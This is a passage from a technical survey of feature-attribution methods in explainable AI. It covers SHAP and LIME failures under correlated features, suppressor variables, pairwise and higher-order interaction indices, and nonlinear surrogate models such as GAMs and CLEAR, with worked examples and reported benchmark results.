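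In a survey of 77 public datasets, the researchers found unstable feature-importance rankings in 68 per cent. They regard this as a lower bound, because the survey had only a 32 per cent chance of detecting instability at their 10 per cent threshold. It probably did miss cases, but the 68 per cent counts datasets, so it does not show how many features were affected or whether they mattered much to the predictions. The survey also measured importance averaged over a dataset, not explanations of single predictions.

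In a simulation that comes closer to individual explanations, they trained 25 models on loan applications with five income features, such as salary and bonus, that had a correlation of 0.7. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for rejection depended on the model.

### What averaging gives up

Averaging avoids the impossibility by giving up completeness. With enough models, interchangeable features get equal importance and tie in the ranking. But the average no longer describes any particular model. If a bank uses the model f = x₁, averaging over retrained models gives x₁ and x₂ importance ½ each, even though the bank's decisions don't depend on x₂. For debugging a model already in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability.

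Averaging can also dilute a strong feature, as SHAP did with the ten copies of one test result. Suppose five models each use a different one of five copies of a feature. In each model, the copy it uses contributes 1 and an independent feature z contributes 0.3. The copy ranks above z in every model, but in the average each copy scores 0.2 and z ranks first.

If two features are similar but not interchangeable, it can take many models to rank them correctly. For worst perimeter and worst area, averages of 25 models still disagreed on the order in 30 per cent of comparisons. The reported rate fell to zero for averages of 50, but probably only because there were 50 models in total, so every average used the same ones. The formula in *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests that it takes about 120 models to rank this pair correctly 95 per cent of the time.

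### High scores for features without information

The reverse error is also possible, because a model may need a feature that carries no information about the target by itself. Such a feature is a suppressor variable. A version of the standard example appears in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). Let

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

where s is the signal to predict and d is independent noise. The model f = x₁ − x₂ subtracts the noise and recovers s exactly. Since x₂ is independent of s, it is useless as a predictor by itself. But if s and d have equal variances, x₁ alone accounts for only half of the variation in s, and adding x₂ accounts for the rest.

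When both features average zero, their marginal SHAP values are x₁ and −x₂. For s = 1 and d = 3, the scores are 4 and −3. For s = 1 and d = −1, x₁ equals its average, so the scores are 0 and 1. In this second case, SHAP attributes the whole output to x₂, the noise measurement, even though x₁ is the only feature with information about s.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while a person's normal blood pressure depends on age. A model can then use age to correct the blood pressure reading, which makes age a suppressor.

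*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives another example, a simulated blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes raises the reading by 40 units, and each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast raises it by 0.4. A large breakfast can therefore explain a high reading that would otherwise suggest diabetes. In the Shapley values, carbohydrates appear as evidence against diabetes, so a reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

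Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, called the statistical association property, that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They list LIME, marginal and conditional SHAP, and counterfactual explanations among the methods that violate it. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction. They do not add up scores, so giving up additivity does not by itself prevent the violation.

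### Correcting for suppressors

For linear models, a simple correction called the activation pattern replaces a feature's weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. Since x₁ − x₂ equals s, the pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that the pattern is also zero for the suppressor in a classification problem. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, assigns the suppressor nonzero importance there.

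The copied feature and the suppressor are opposite cases:

| Model | Does it use x₂? | Is x₂ alone informative about the target? | Weight of x₂ | Activation pattern of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied feature, f = x₁ | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Suppressor, f = x₁ − x₂ | Yes | No | −1 | 0 |

The weights describe which inputs the model uses, and the activation pattern describes which inputs are associated with its output.

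Two methods from 2025 extend the activation pattern to nonlinear models. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) introduces PatternGAM, which applies to generalized additive models. These models learn a curve for a suppressor that is not flat, because they use the suppressor to cancel noise. PatternGAM fits each learned curve to the target separately, which flattens the curve if the feature carries no information about the target.

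The method can change how people interpret a medical model. In their 2026 presentation of this work, Clark and colleagues described three types of feature in a model of hospital mortality. Some were ordinary suppressors. Others were somewhat informative, but the model used them in the opposite direction to their own association with mortality. The rest were much like the copied feature: they predicted mortality on their own, but the full model did not use them.

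*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents PatternLocal, a method that corrects explanations of single predictions. PatternLocal first fits a local linear model with LIME or Kernel SHAP. It then weights real training examples by their closeness to the input and computes an activation pattern from the local model's outputs on those examples.

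Their example combines a suppressor with an XOR-like rule. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where x₃ is the suppressor, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose slopes with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, these slopes are −1, 1 and 2, so a local linear explanation gives x₃ the largest score. PatternLocal reduces that score to zero.

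That derivation assumes that giving nearby examples more weight leaves the covariances between the features unchanged, which is true only for a wide neighbourhood. The correction weakens as the explanation becomes more local. For example, take the simpler model x₁ − x₂, with s and d standard normal and examples weighted by a Gaussian curve around the input. The PatternLocal scores (without regularization) are 1 and 0 when the curve is very wide, and ⅔ and −⅓ when its standard deviation is 1. As the neighbourhood shrinks, they approach ½ and −½, so the suppressor's score again becomes equal in magnitude to that of the other feature.

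### Results on images

Both teams tested their methods on *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a benchmark of small images in which the class depends on shapes against a noisy background. Smoothing the noise correlates background pixels with pixels inside the shapes, so a model can use the background to remove noise from the shapes. Explanations score lower if they assign importance to pixels outside the shapes.

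Clark and colleagues report significant improvements for PatternGAM over popular attribution methods. PatternLocal did much better than the other methods on the XOR task and on randomly moved and rotated shapes. But with smoothed noise and moving shapes, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which ignore the model. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods' settings against the known correct answers, which users with real data don't have, and PatternLocal had more settings to tune than LIME.

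Tests on brain scans with artificial lesions gave mixed results. Gjølbye and colleagues measured error as the average distance that importance would have to move to match the lesions. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.101, compared with 0.166 for PatternLocal and 0.171 for LIME. When they counted only regions with scores above 0.9, PatternLocal had the lowest error, 0.102, compared with 0.166 for integrated gradients. Even then, 83 per cent of PatternLocal's importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54 per cent for integrated gradients.

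Uninformative parts of an image can score high even when the network does not use them as suppressors. In *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), networks learned to tell cats from dogs in three versions of a dataset. The training images had a watermark mostly on dogs, equally often on both animals, or not at all. Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, highlighted the watermark in test images in all three cases. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in its relative importance, while its presence in the test image explained more than 45 per cent. The experiment did not include LIME or Kernel SHAP, but it shows that a high score for a background region is poor evidence that the network learned to use it as a suppressor.

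### Correcting for suppressors can hide interactions

Martin and Haufe object that the 2025 corrections, which rely on the association between one feature and an output, miss information that features carry only jointly. Their example, the product of two independent 0/1 features, does not quite show this, because each feature is correlated with the product. XOR is a better example, since neither input is informative by itself and an activation pattern over the whole dataset would give both inputs zero. PatternLocal can avoid this by working in a region where one input has a consistent effect, but this requires a narrower neighbourhood, where its correction for suppressors is weaker.

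Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, keeps the other features in the calculation but treats them as set by an experimenter instead of observed. If an experimenter fixes the glucose reading, knowing the size of breakfast doesn't help predict diabetes, so carbohydrates score zero. The method can still detect joint effects, but it requires a known causal graph, and its scores describe how the features relate to the target, not what a particular model computes.

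### Whether a suppressor's score is an error

One can object that none of this needs correcting, because a suppressor's score correctly describes the model. If x₂ changes and x₁ stays fixed, the output of x₁ − x₂ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. An explanation that gives x₂ a score of zero would be wrong about this effect.

Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a feature in such cases, since the output is statistically independent of x₂. They add that intervening on x₂ would not affect the output. This is true if the intervention changes the noise itself, which enters both features and cancels, but not if only the recorded value of x₂ changes, for example because a sensor fails.

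The objection therefore holds for anyone who wants to know how the model responds to its inputs, but not for a doctor who checks the explanation against medical knowledge, as in the flu example. If the explanation lists age near the top for a disease unrelated to age, the doctor might reject a model that uses age correctly.

The corrected explanation carries the opposite risk. It masks x₂ under the definition used here, since the prediction depends on x₂ but x₂ gets a score of zero because x₁ contains the same noise. If s and d have equal variances, a developer who dropped x₂ because of that score would be left with a feature that accounts for only half of the variation in the target.

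## Scores for pairs and groups of features

The smallest step beyond an additive explanation is to add one number for each pair of features. For features 1 and 2, that number is the joint effect,

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(0)

which is zero if the two features do not interact.

At the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the pair score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR and 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for XOR.

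| Rule | SHAP | Effect of each feature alone | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | +1 |
| OR | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −2 |

The sign of the pair score distinguishes AND from OR, which had the same SHAP values. AND has a positive score because the prediction needs both symptoms. OR has a negative score because either symptom is enough, so the second adds nothing. Under XOR, the second symptom cancels the first, so the score is twice as negative. The signs are the same with the uniform background, where the scores are ¼ for AND, −¼ for OR and −½ for XOR. The additive function −½ + ¾x₁ + ¾x₂ has the same SHAP values as AND on that background, but its pair score is zero.

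Pair scores also reveal the masked feature in the earlier example f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where x₁ gets an attribution of zero. The pair score of −0.8 shows that x₁ matters and that its effect depends on x₂.

### Reading the sign

A positive pair score can mean that two features are redundant, not just that both are needed. This happens in the AND model when we explain a patient with neither symptom against a baseline patient with both. The output falls from 1 to 0, and either missing symptom is enough to cause the fall. Each single effect is −1, and the pair score is +1.

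Oh pointed out that negative scores are ambiguous, and the rule "x₁ and not x₂" is an example. Its pair score at (1, 1) is −1, the same as for OR, but its single effects are 1 and 0. Interpreting the pair score therefore requires the single effects as well.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, found redundancy of this kind in a random forest that predicts Boston house prices. When a predicted price was below average, the single-feature effects were negative but the pair scores were positive. They suspect that correlation between the features causes this. Since they replaced absent features with fixed averages, the overlap must come from the function the forest learned, not from the way features were removed.

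### Four ways to handle larger interactions

With more than two features, a pair score depends on which other features are present. If T is the set of those others, the score for features i and j is

δ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

The main indices average this quantity over T in different ways, so they differ in how they assign effects that involve three or more features.

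- The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens defined in 1999, fuses i and j into one player and averages δ over the sets of features that arrive before it in a random order. A three-way effect adds half its size to each of its three pairs, so the pair scores can exceed the effect they share.
- n-Shapley values use the Shapley interaction index for groups of n features and adjust the scores of smaller groups so that everything adds up to the prediction. For n = 2, a feature's own score is its SHAP value minus half the sum of its pair scores.
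- The Shapley-Taylor index, when limited to pairs, gives each feature only its effect alone, v(i) − v(0). It divides every larger effect equally among the pairs involved.
- Faith-Shap fits a sum of single and pair terms to the value function by least squares, with the same weights as Kernel SHAP. The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set.

Consider f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3, which seems natural. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, a total of 1.5c, although the product term adds only c to the output. To correct for the excess, n-Shapley values (with n = 2) and Faith-Shap lower each feature's own score to 1 − c/6. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that such a score can be negative even though the feature always raises the output. They give the score as 1 − c/3, but with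 that value the scores would not add up to the prediction.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, respond with an example on which Shapley-Taylor does poorly. In a team of 11 people, each person contributes 1 and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, but anyone working alone produces nothing.

| Index | Score per person | Score per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| n-Shapley, n = 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
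| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

Shapley-Taylor bases its individual scores entirely on the one exceptional case, so its pair scores must be positive to reach the right total. Faith-Shap comes close to the individual score of 1 and pair score of −0.1 that describe every team of two or more. The n-Shapley values show no interaction. Each example favors the index its inventors propose, so neither shows which index is better. Shapley-Taylor suits a user who cares about what a feature does alone, while Faith-Shap suits one who wants a summary of all combinations.

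The choice of index matters only when the model has interactions larger than the index's order. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that if no interaction in the model involves more than n features, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n all agree and recover the model's true components. The result holds for marginal removal, and for conditional removal if the features are independent. The switch function from the proofs has no interaction of more than two features, so at order 2 all three indices show the two opposing joint effects that cancelled in the switch's SHAP value.

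Pair scores also help with redundancy. In the model with ten copies of a test result, SHAP gave each copy 0.1 and ranked the minor feature z first with 0.2. Adding pair scores raises each copy's own score to 1 under Shapley-Taylor, 0.6 under n-Shapley and about 0.35 under Faith-Shap, while z stays at 0.2. The copies then outrank z, but the explanation also includes 45 pair scores, each between −0.05 and −0.2 depending on the method.

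### Three-way effects hidden behind pairs

Parity, the three-feature version of XOR, outputs 1 when an odd number of the features are on. It shows what happens when an explanation scores no group larger than a pair. The table compares parity with three other rules at the input (1, 1, 1), using a baseline of zeros. The other rules are the average of the features, a majority vote (at least two on), and an AND of all three. Each cell gives the score per feature, then the score per pair.

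| Rule | n-Shapley (n = 2) and Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| Average | ⅓, 0 | ⅓, 0 |
| Majority | ⅓, 0 | 0, ⅓ |
| Parity | ⅓, 0 | 1, −⅔ |
| AND of three | −⅙, ½ | 0, ⅓ |

n-Shapley and Faith-Shap give parity the same explanation as a plain average, with no sign of any interaction. The reason is the same cancellation that produced zeros in SHAP, one level higher. Two features of the parity rule have a joint effect of −2 when the third is absent and +2 when it is present, and the mean is zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues had already noticed the zeros for majority votes under the Shapley interaction index.

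Shapley-Taylor distinguishes parity from the average, but it gives majority, where any two features suffice, the same scores as the AND of three, where all three are needed. Additive attributions similarly fail to distinguish OR from AND.

A three-way term would resolve both cases. For parity, the effects of one, two and three features are 1, −2 and 4, and for majority they are 0, 1 and −2. But the same problem can occur with four features. Bordt and von Luxburg note that different functions can share the same n-Shapley values whenever n is smaller than the number of features.

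Pair scores can also be nonzero when there are no pairwise effects. With a uniform background, the parity of three features has no single or pairwise effects, only a three-way effect of ½. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley still give each pair a score of ¼, and Shapley-Taylor gives ⅙.

Effects among many features are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested checkerboard functions, which resemble parity, and estimated the value function using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples. With enough samples, they measured a three-way effect precisely. They could detect a seven-way effect but not measure it precisely, and small samples produced spurious lower-order effects.

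### Integrated Hessians

For neural networks, derivatives can take the place of feature removal. Integrated gradients scores a feature by accumulating its slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply this method to its own output. They treat the score of feature i as a function of the input and ask how much feature j contributes to it. The resulting interaction score is

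Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

where x′ is the baseline. The method, Integrated Hessians, needs access to the network's derivatives, so it does not work on a black box.

Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on a network that represents XOR, with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gave (0, 0) and (1, 1) identical attributions, although (0, 0) is the baseline and at (1, 1) two effects cancel. Integrated Hessians showed a negative interaction at (1, 1) and none at (0, 0). The network's output is flat around all four inputs, so second derivatives there would have been zero, and the interaction appears only along the path from the baseline.

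The sign of an Integrated Hessians score is reliable here, but its size needs careful interpretation. For the smooth XOR function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the method gives −½ for each ordering of the pair and ½ for each feature alone. The removal-based values are −2 for the pair and 1 for each feature, so Integrated Hessians counts half of the interaction in the single-feature terms. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows the same problem with x₁ + x₁x₂². With a baseline of zeros, x₂ has no effect alone, yet Integrated Hessians assigns 4/9 of the joint term to x₂ by itself. The paper's alternative keeps feature i in place and measures how its attribution changes as other features join, which gives x₂ a single effect of zero.

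ReLU networks pose another difficulty because they are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores, without retraining the network.

One application of Integrated Hessians shows weak masking in practice. A network predicted how patients' leukaemia cells would respond to pairs of drugs. Venetoclax was the most important feature, but its attribution varied widely between samples for no visible reason. Integrated Hessians traced part of the variation to a negative interaction with another drug, Artemisinin, and external data supported that interaction.

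### One score for a whole group

Another option is to stop dividing joint effects at all. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use the example

f = X₁ + 2X₂X₃

with independent features that average zero and the input (1, 1, 1). SHAP gives all three features a score of 1. Yet setting X₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting X₂ or X₃ to zero lowers it by 2. Shapley Sets puts X₂ and X₃ in one group and gives X₁ a score of 1 and the group a score of 2.

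The algorithm finds the groups by comparing the effect of adding two sets of features at once with the sum of their separate effects. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the algorithm splits one set in half and repeats the test until it has isolated the features that interact. It doesn't check every subset, and the number of tests grows roughly as n log n for n features.

On three artificial functions of seven features, Shapley Sets found the right groups and made no error, while SHAP's average error ranged from 0.34 to 1.14. The comparison favoured Shapley Sets because Sivill and Flach took the whole group's value as the correct score for each member, which SHAP could not match because it divides that value. They also removed features from house-price predictions in order of importance, and the output moved towards its target faster with grouping than with Kernel SHAP. They attribute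 Kernel SHAP's result to interacting features "masking each other's importance".

Grouping avoids misleading divisions of credit, but it doesn't show how the features in a group combine. At (1, 1), AND and OR both get a group score of 1, which shows that the symptoms belong together but not whether both are needed. XOR gets 0, so the group appears to do nothing.

The groups can also become too large to be useful. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that for X₁X₂X₃, the method returns one score for all three features. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄, it returns one score for all four, because each product shares a feature with the next. Many trained models have enough interactions to link most of their features, and the explanation then only restates the prediction. A higher threshold yields smaller groups by ignoring weak interactions. With conditional removal, Sivill and Flach found that the groups varied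 considerably with the threshold, because correlated features can count as interacting.

### The shape of an interaction

A pair score describes the interaction between two features at one input, so it cannot show whether that interaction grows steadily, levels off or changes sign at other inputs. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover the interaction's shape across a dataset.

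The user picks one feature of interest, and SAILS divides its range into intervals. For each data point, SAILS moves that feature from one end of the interval containing it to the other, holds the other features fixed and records the slope of the output. For f = x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. At a fixed x₁, the slope depends only on x₂, and only because the two features interact. SAILS therefore fits a generalized additive model to the slopes in each interval, with one curve for each of the other features.

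Comparing the curves across intervals shows the type of interaction. If the curve stays the same, the interaction is linear in the feature of interest. If only its scale changes, the interaction is a product of two single-feature functions. Otherwise, SAILS adds up the slopes to plot the interaction.

Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on known functions of nine features. With independent features and only pairwise interactions, it detected the interactions with few false alarms and classified them perfectly. When features were correlated, it still detected interactions reliably but classified them less accurately. At a correlation of about 0.85, it could not compute its test for products, because the intervals no longer shared a common range of the other feature. Adding the term x₁x₂x₃ prevented it from recognizing any product, including products of features outside that term. The interval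 models assume that interactions involve at most two features, so interactions among three or more distort the curves.

Another example applies SAILS to a boosted-tree model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, with solar radiation as the feature of interest. Low radiation raised predicted consumption at low temperatures, probably because of lighting and heating, and high radiation raised it at high temperatures, probably because of cooling. A single pair score would have given only a positive or negative sign for one hour of data. SAILS shows the whole pattern, but it describes the model across the data rather than explaining one prediction.

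### Costs and software

A model with d features has d(d − 1)/2 pairs to score, which is 45 for 10 features and 4,950 for 100. Including triples adds another 161,700 scores in the 100-feature case. Exact indices, like exact SHAP values, require evaluating all 2^d sets of features, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30.

Sampling reduces the computation. Tsai and colleagues measured how many model evaluations each index needed to bring the average squared error of its pair scores below 0.001:

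| Index | Film reviews, 15 words | Bank marketing, 17 features |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Enumerating every subset would have taken 32,768 and 131,072 evaluations. Part of Faith-Shap's advantage comes from its estimator, a regression that favours sparse solutions, whereas the other two indices were estimated by sampling random feature orders.

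A long list of scores is hard to shorten without hiding something. The method in *Can I trust you more?* ranks the interactions by strength and adds them one at a time, so a user can stop once the local model fits well enough. Baniecki and colleagues instead let the user choose one feature and see only how the other d − 1 features affect its attribution. Sometimes a different kind of explanation is shorter. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high degrees of interaction in nearest-neighbour classifiers, but one can explain a prediction from such a classifier by showing the few training examples behind it.

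The nshap package from Bordt and von Luxburg computes n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, but it evaluates every subset of features, so it is practical only when there are few of them. The Python package shapiq (2024) estimates the same indices for interactions of any order and can explain a black box with marginal removal.

The estimators still trade speed against accuracy. According to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), SHAP-IQ is fast but inaccurate, while KernelSHAP-IQ is accurate but needs an impractical number of evaluations for larger interactions. The paper instead fits decision trees to the value function and reads the interactions from the trees. *PolySHAP* (2026) extends the Faith-Shap regression to a chosen set of interaction terms, so the user does not have to include every term of a given size. It aims to estimate ordinary Shapley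 values more accurately, so modelling interactions can improve even an explanation that does not report them.

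## Nonlinear surrogate models: curves, equations with joint terms, and trees

LIME fits a weighted sum of features to the black box's outputs, and this surrogate model cannot represent curvature or interactions between features. One can replace the sum with a separate curve for each feature, an equation that includes products of features, or a decision tree. These three nonlinear surrogates remove different sources of masking.

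### One curve per feature

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each feature's constant with a curve:

g(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

This is enough to reveal effects that curvature hides, as in the earlier examples of x² and the two single-feature models from Bilodeau and colleagues.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, train a GAM whose curves approximate SHAP values. Kernel SHAP runs a regression at a single input to find one constant per feature. InstaSHAP runs a similar regression over the whole dataset and finds one curve per feature. Leaving out the constant term, it minimizes the average of

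[ v(S) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ(xᵢ) ]²

over inputs x and sets S, with Kernel SHAP's weights for the sets and conditional removal for v. After training, the score of feature i is simply the height of its curve at xᵢ.

That height cannot depend on any other feature, whereas a SHAP value can. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP values over all inputs are enough to test any hypothesis about a class of models if and only if no model in the class has an interaction. They therefore suggest training a GAM on the same data and being wary of SHAP if the GAM cannot match the black box. In the table, the bicycle figures are errors, so lower is better, and the other figures are accuracies.

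| Task | Black box | One curve per feature | With joint terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle demand (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species on a plot of land | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

The effect of the hour on bicycle demand depends on whether it is a working day, and separate curves for hour and working day cannot show this. For the bird images, each curve described one patch, and the joint terms covered blocks of three by three patches. The remaining gap may come from interactions between distant patches, but Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a better GAM might close some of it.

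SHAP scores can be misleading even when a model passes the check. For example, a GAM fits the earlier model f = x₁ perfectly, but conditional SHAP gives a nonzero score to the correlated feature x₂, which the model does not use. This is consistent with Enouen and Liu's theory, because correlated inputs can create interactions under conditional removal even in an additive model. Failing the check is more informative, but the gap in accuracy does not identify which features have misleading scores.

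### Predicting the black box from part of its input

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, also learn one function per feature. They treat a feature as important if knowing its value helps to predict the black box's output. For a random subset J of the features, their surrogate predicts

C(x) ≈ F( G + Σ_{j∈J} fⱼ(xⱼ) )

where C(x) is the black box's output for the full input and G is a constant. F leaves the sum unchanged for numerical outputs and turns it into a probability for classification. Each feature enters J with probability p, and the score of feature j is fⱼ(xⱼ).

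Rule of Thumb needs only recorded inputs and outputs. In a test on a language model that predicted the outcome of court appeals in India, its first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one took less than a tenth of a millisecond. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77 for agreement with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, compared with 0.74 for SHAP, 0.62 for LIME and 0.47 for random scores. These scores measure agreement with people, who may have relied on different passages than the model did.

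Tests on models designed to hide their reliance on race or gender from LIME and SHAP provide stronger evidence. In each of ten experiments, Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89 per cent of explanations. LIME and SHAP did so in at most 5 per cent, with one exception. Rule of Thumb avoids the deception because it never queries the model on artificial inputs.

### Why additive curves miss XOR

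The random subsets do not help with interactions. Let C be the XOR of two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 0 or 1 with probability ½, and write C = ½ + r. Then r is ½ if the inputs differ and −½ if they match, so r averages zero when either input alone is fixed at 0 or 1.

Write the surrogate's prediction for a subset J as ½ + h. Because the surrogate is additive, h is a constant plus a function of x₁, a function of x₂, or both. With squared loss, the error is

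(r − h)² = r² − 2rh + h²

The term r² is always ¼. The average of rh is zero, because every part of h depends on at most one input. The average error is therefore ¼ plus the average of h², which is smallest when h = 0 for every subset. Setting h = 0 for the empty subset gives G = ½, and setting h = 0 for the subsets with one feature then gives f₁ = f₂ = 0.

Both inputs score zero everywhere, although flipping either one flips the output. The same happens with log loss, the usual choice for classification, and with InstaSHAP's single curves. Ordinary SHAP with a uniform background gives both inputs nonzero scores, because its score for x₁ can depend on x₂. Replacing SHAP's constants with curves therefore makes the masking worse in this example.

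Rule of Thumb also gives AND and OR the same scores. Knowing that a patient has one symptom raises the expected output from ¼ to ½ under AND, and from ¾ to 1 under OR. At (1, 1), each feature therefore scores ¼ in both models.

### Correlated features under random subsets

Training on random subsets can also create masking that an ordinary GAM would avoid. Suppose two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and each enters the subset with probability ½. Minimizing the squared loss gives these functions:

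| Black box | Rule of Thumb | Ordinary GAM |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.75x₁ and 0.56x₂ | x₁ and 0 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.18x₁ and −0.18x₂ | x₁ and −x₂ |

When the subset omits x₁, x₂ acts as a proxy for it, so x₂ receives a nonzero attribution even if the black box doesn't use x₂. In the second model, each feature acts as a proxy for the other with the wrong sign, so both attributions are close to zero even though both effects are strong.

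This matters for audits, one of the method's main applications. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product recommendation system, which outsiders cannot query freely. The usual workaround is to train a model to mimic the system and then explain that model. Two random forests trained this way predicted the recommendations with the same accuracy, 0.69, but their SHAP values ranked the features differently. Using Rule of Thumb, which does not require a mimic, they found that recommendations depended both on whether Amazon sold the product and on whether it had an Amazon brand. However, these two features are probably correlated, so one may have scored highly only because of its correlation with the other.

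Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with diabetes, then trained a model on all the features. Rule of Thumb gave age almost no importance, while LIME and SHAP gave it some. Rule of Thumb's low score is a success if the user wants to learn about the disease, but it would mask part of how the model works if the model used age as a suppressor variable, to correct another measurement.

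### Equations with joint terms

A product of two features solves the problem that separate curves cannot. On inputs of 0 and 1, the three rules are

- AND: x₁x₂
- OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂
- XOR: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The coefficients are the single effects and pair scores for the baseline (0, 0). Each equation is exact, so LIME's kernel width no longer changes the explanation.

White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, introduced CLEAR, a method that uses local equations of this kind. CLEAR first changes one feature at a time, with the others fixed, to find the smallest change that flips the black box's classification. It then generates 50,000 artificial inputs and selects about 200 near the original, balanced between the classes. It fits a linear or logistic regression to the selected inputs and requires it to pass through the original prediction.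 The equation can include squared features, products of two features and indicator variables.

CLEAR checks the equation by using it to predict the changes that flip the classification. In one example, a neural network gave a patient a 69 per cent probability of diabetes. According to the equation, lowering glucose by 0.512 (on a standardized scale) would bring the probability down to 50 per cent. The reduction actually needed was 0.557, so the error was 0.045.

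The next table shows how often this error was below 0.25. The middle column is for a version of CLEAR that adds the known flips to the data used to fit the equation.

| Dataset | CLEAR | CLEAR, fitted to known flips | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 80% | 80% | 26% |
| Iris flowers | 80% | 99.8% | 30% |
| Diabetes | 57% | 77% | 20% |
| Credit default | 39% | 55% | 12% |
| Breast cancer | 54% | 81% | 14% |

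Part of CLEAR's advantage comes from how it chooses its samples. Without the squares and products, CLEAR was less accurate but still much more accurate than LIME. LIME was not designed to predict where a classification flips, but White and d'Avila Garcez argue that a satisfactory explanation should do so. They also show that other measures of fit can be misleading. On the credit data, LIME's equations agreed with the black box's classification for over 94 per cent of inputs but predicted only 12 per cent of the flips accurately.

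The test is a weak check for masking because it changes only one feature at a time, which provides little evidence about the joint terms. For AND at (1, 1), the additive equation x₁ + x₂ − 1 correctly predicts the result of removing either symptom, so it would pass. For OR at (1, 1), removing one symptom never flips the prediction, so there is nothing to check. For future work, White and d'Avila Garcez suggest adding counterfactuals that change several features at once.

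Accurate equations were also long. The results in the table are for equations with up to 14 terms. With a limit of eight, CLEAR's accuracy on the income data fell from 80 to 35 per cent. Products of two features also cannot represent every interaction. For example, the parity of three features has only a three-way effect when inputs are weighted evenly, so the best equation with squares and pairwise products is a constant.

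### Several image segments that each suffice

*Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) extends CLEAR to images. A generative network produces a healthy version of a diseased X-ray. CLEAR Image divides the X-ray into segments, replaces up to four at a time with their healthy counterparts, and fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs. The regression treats each segment as a 0/1 variable and can include interaction terms.

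In an image, the method looks for redundancy between segments, a case of what philosophers call overdetermination. For example, if two vandals throw rocks at a window at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it, the breakage is overdetermined.

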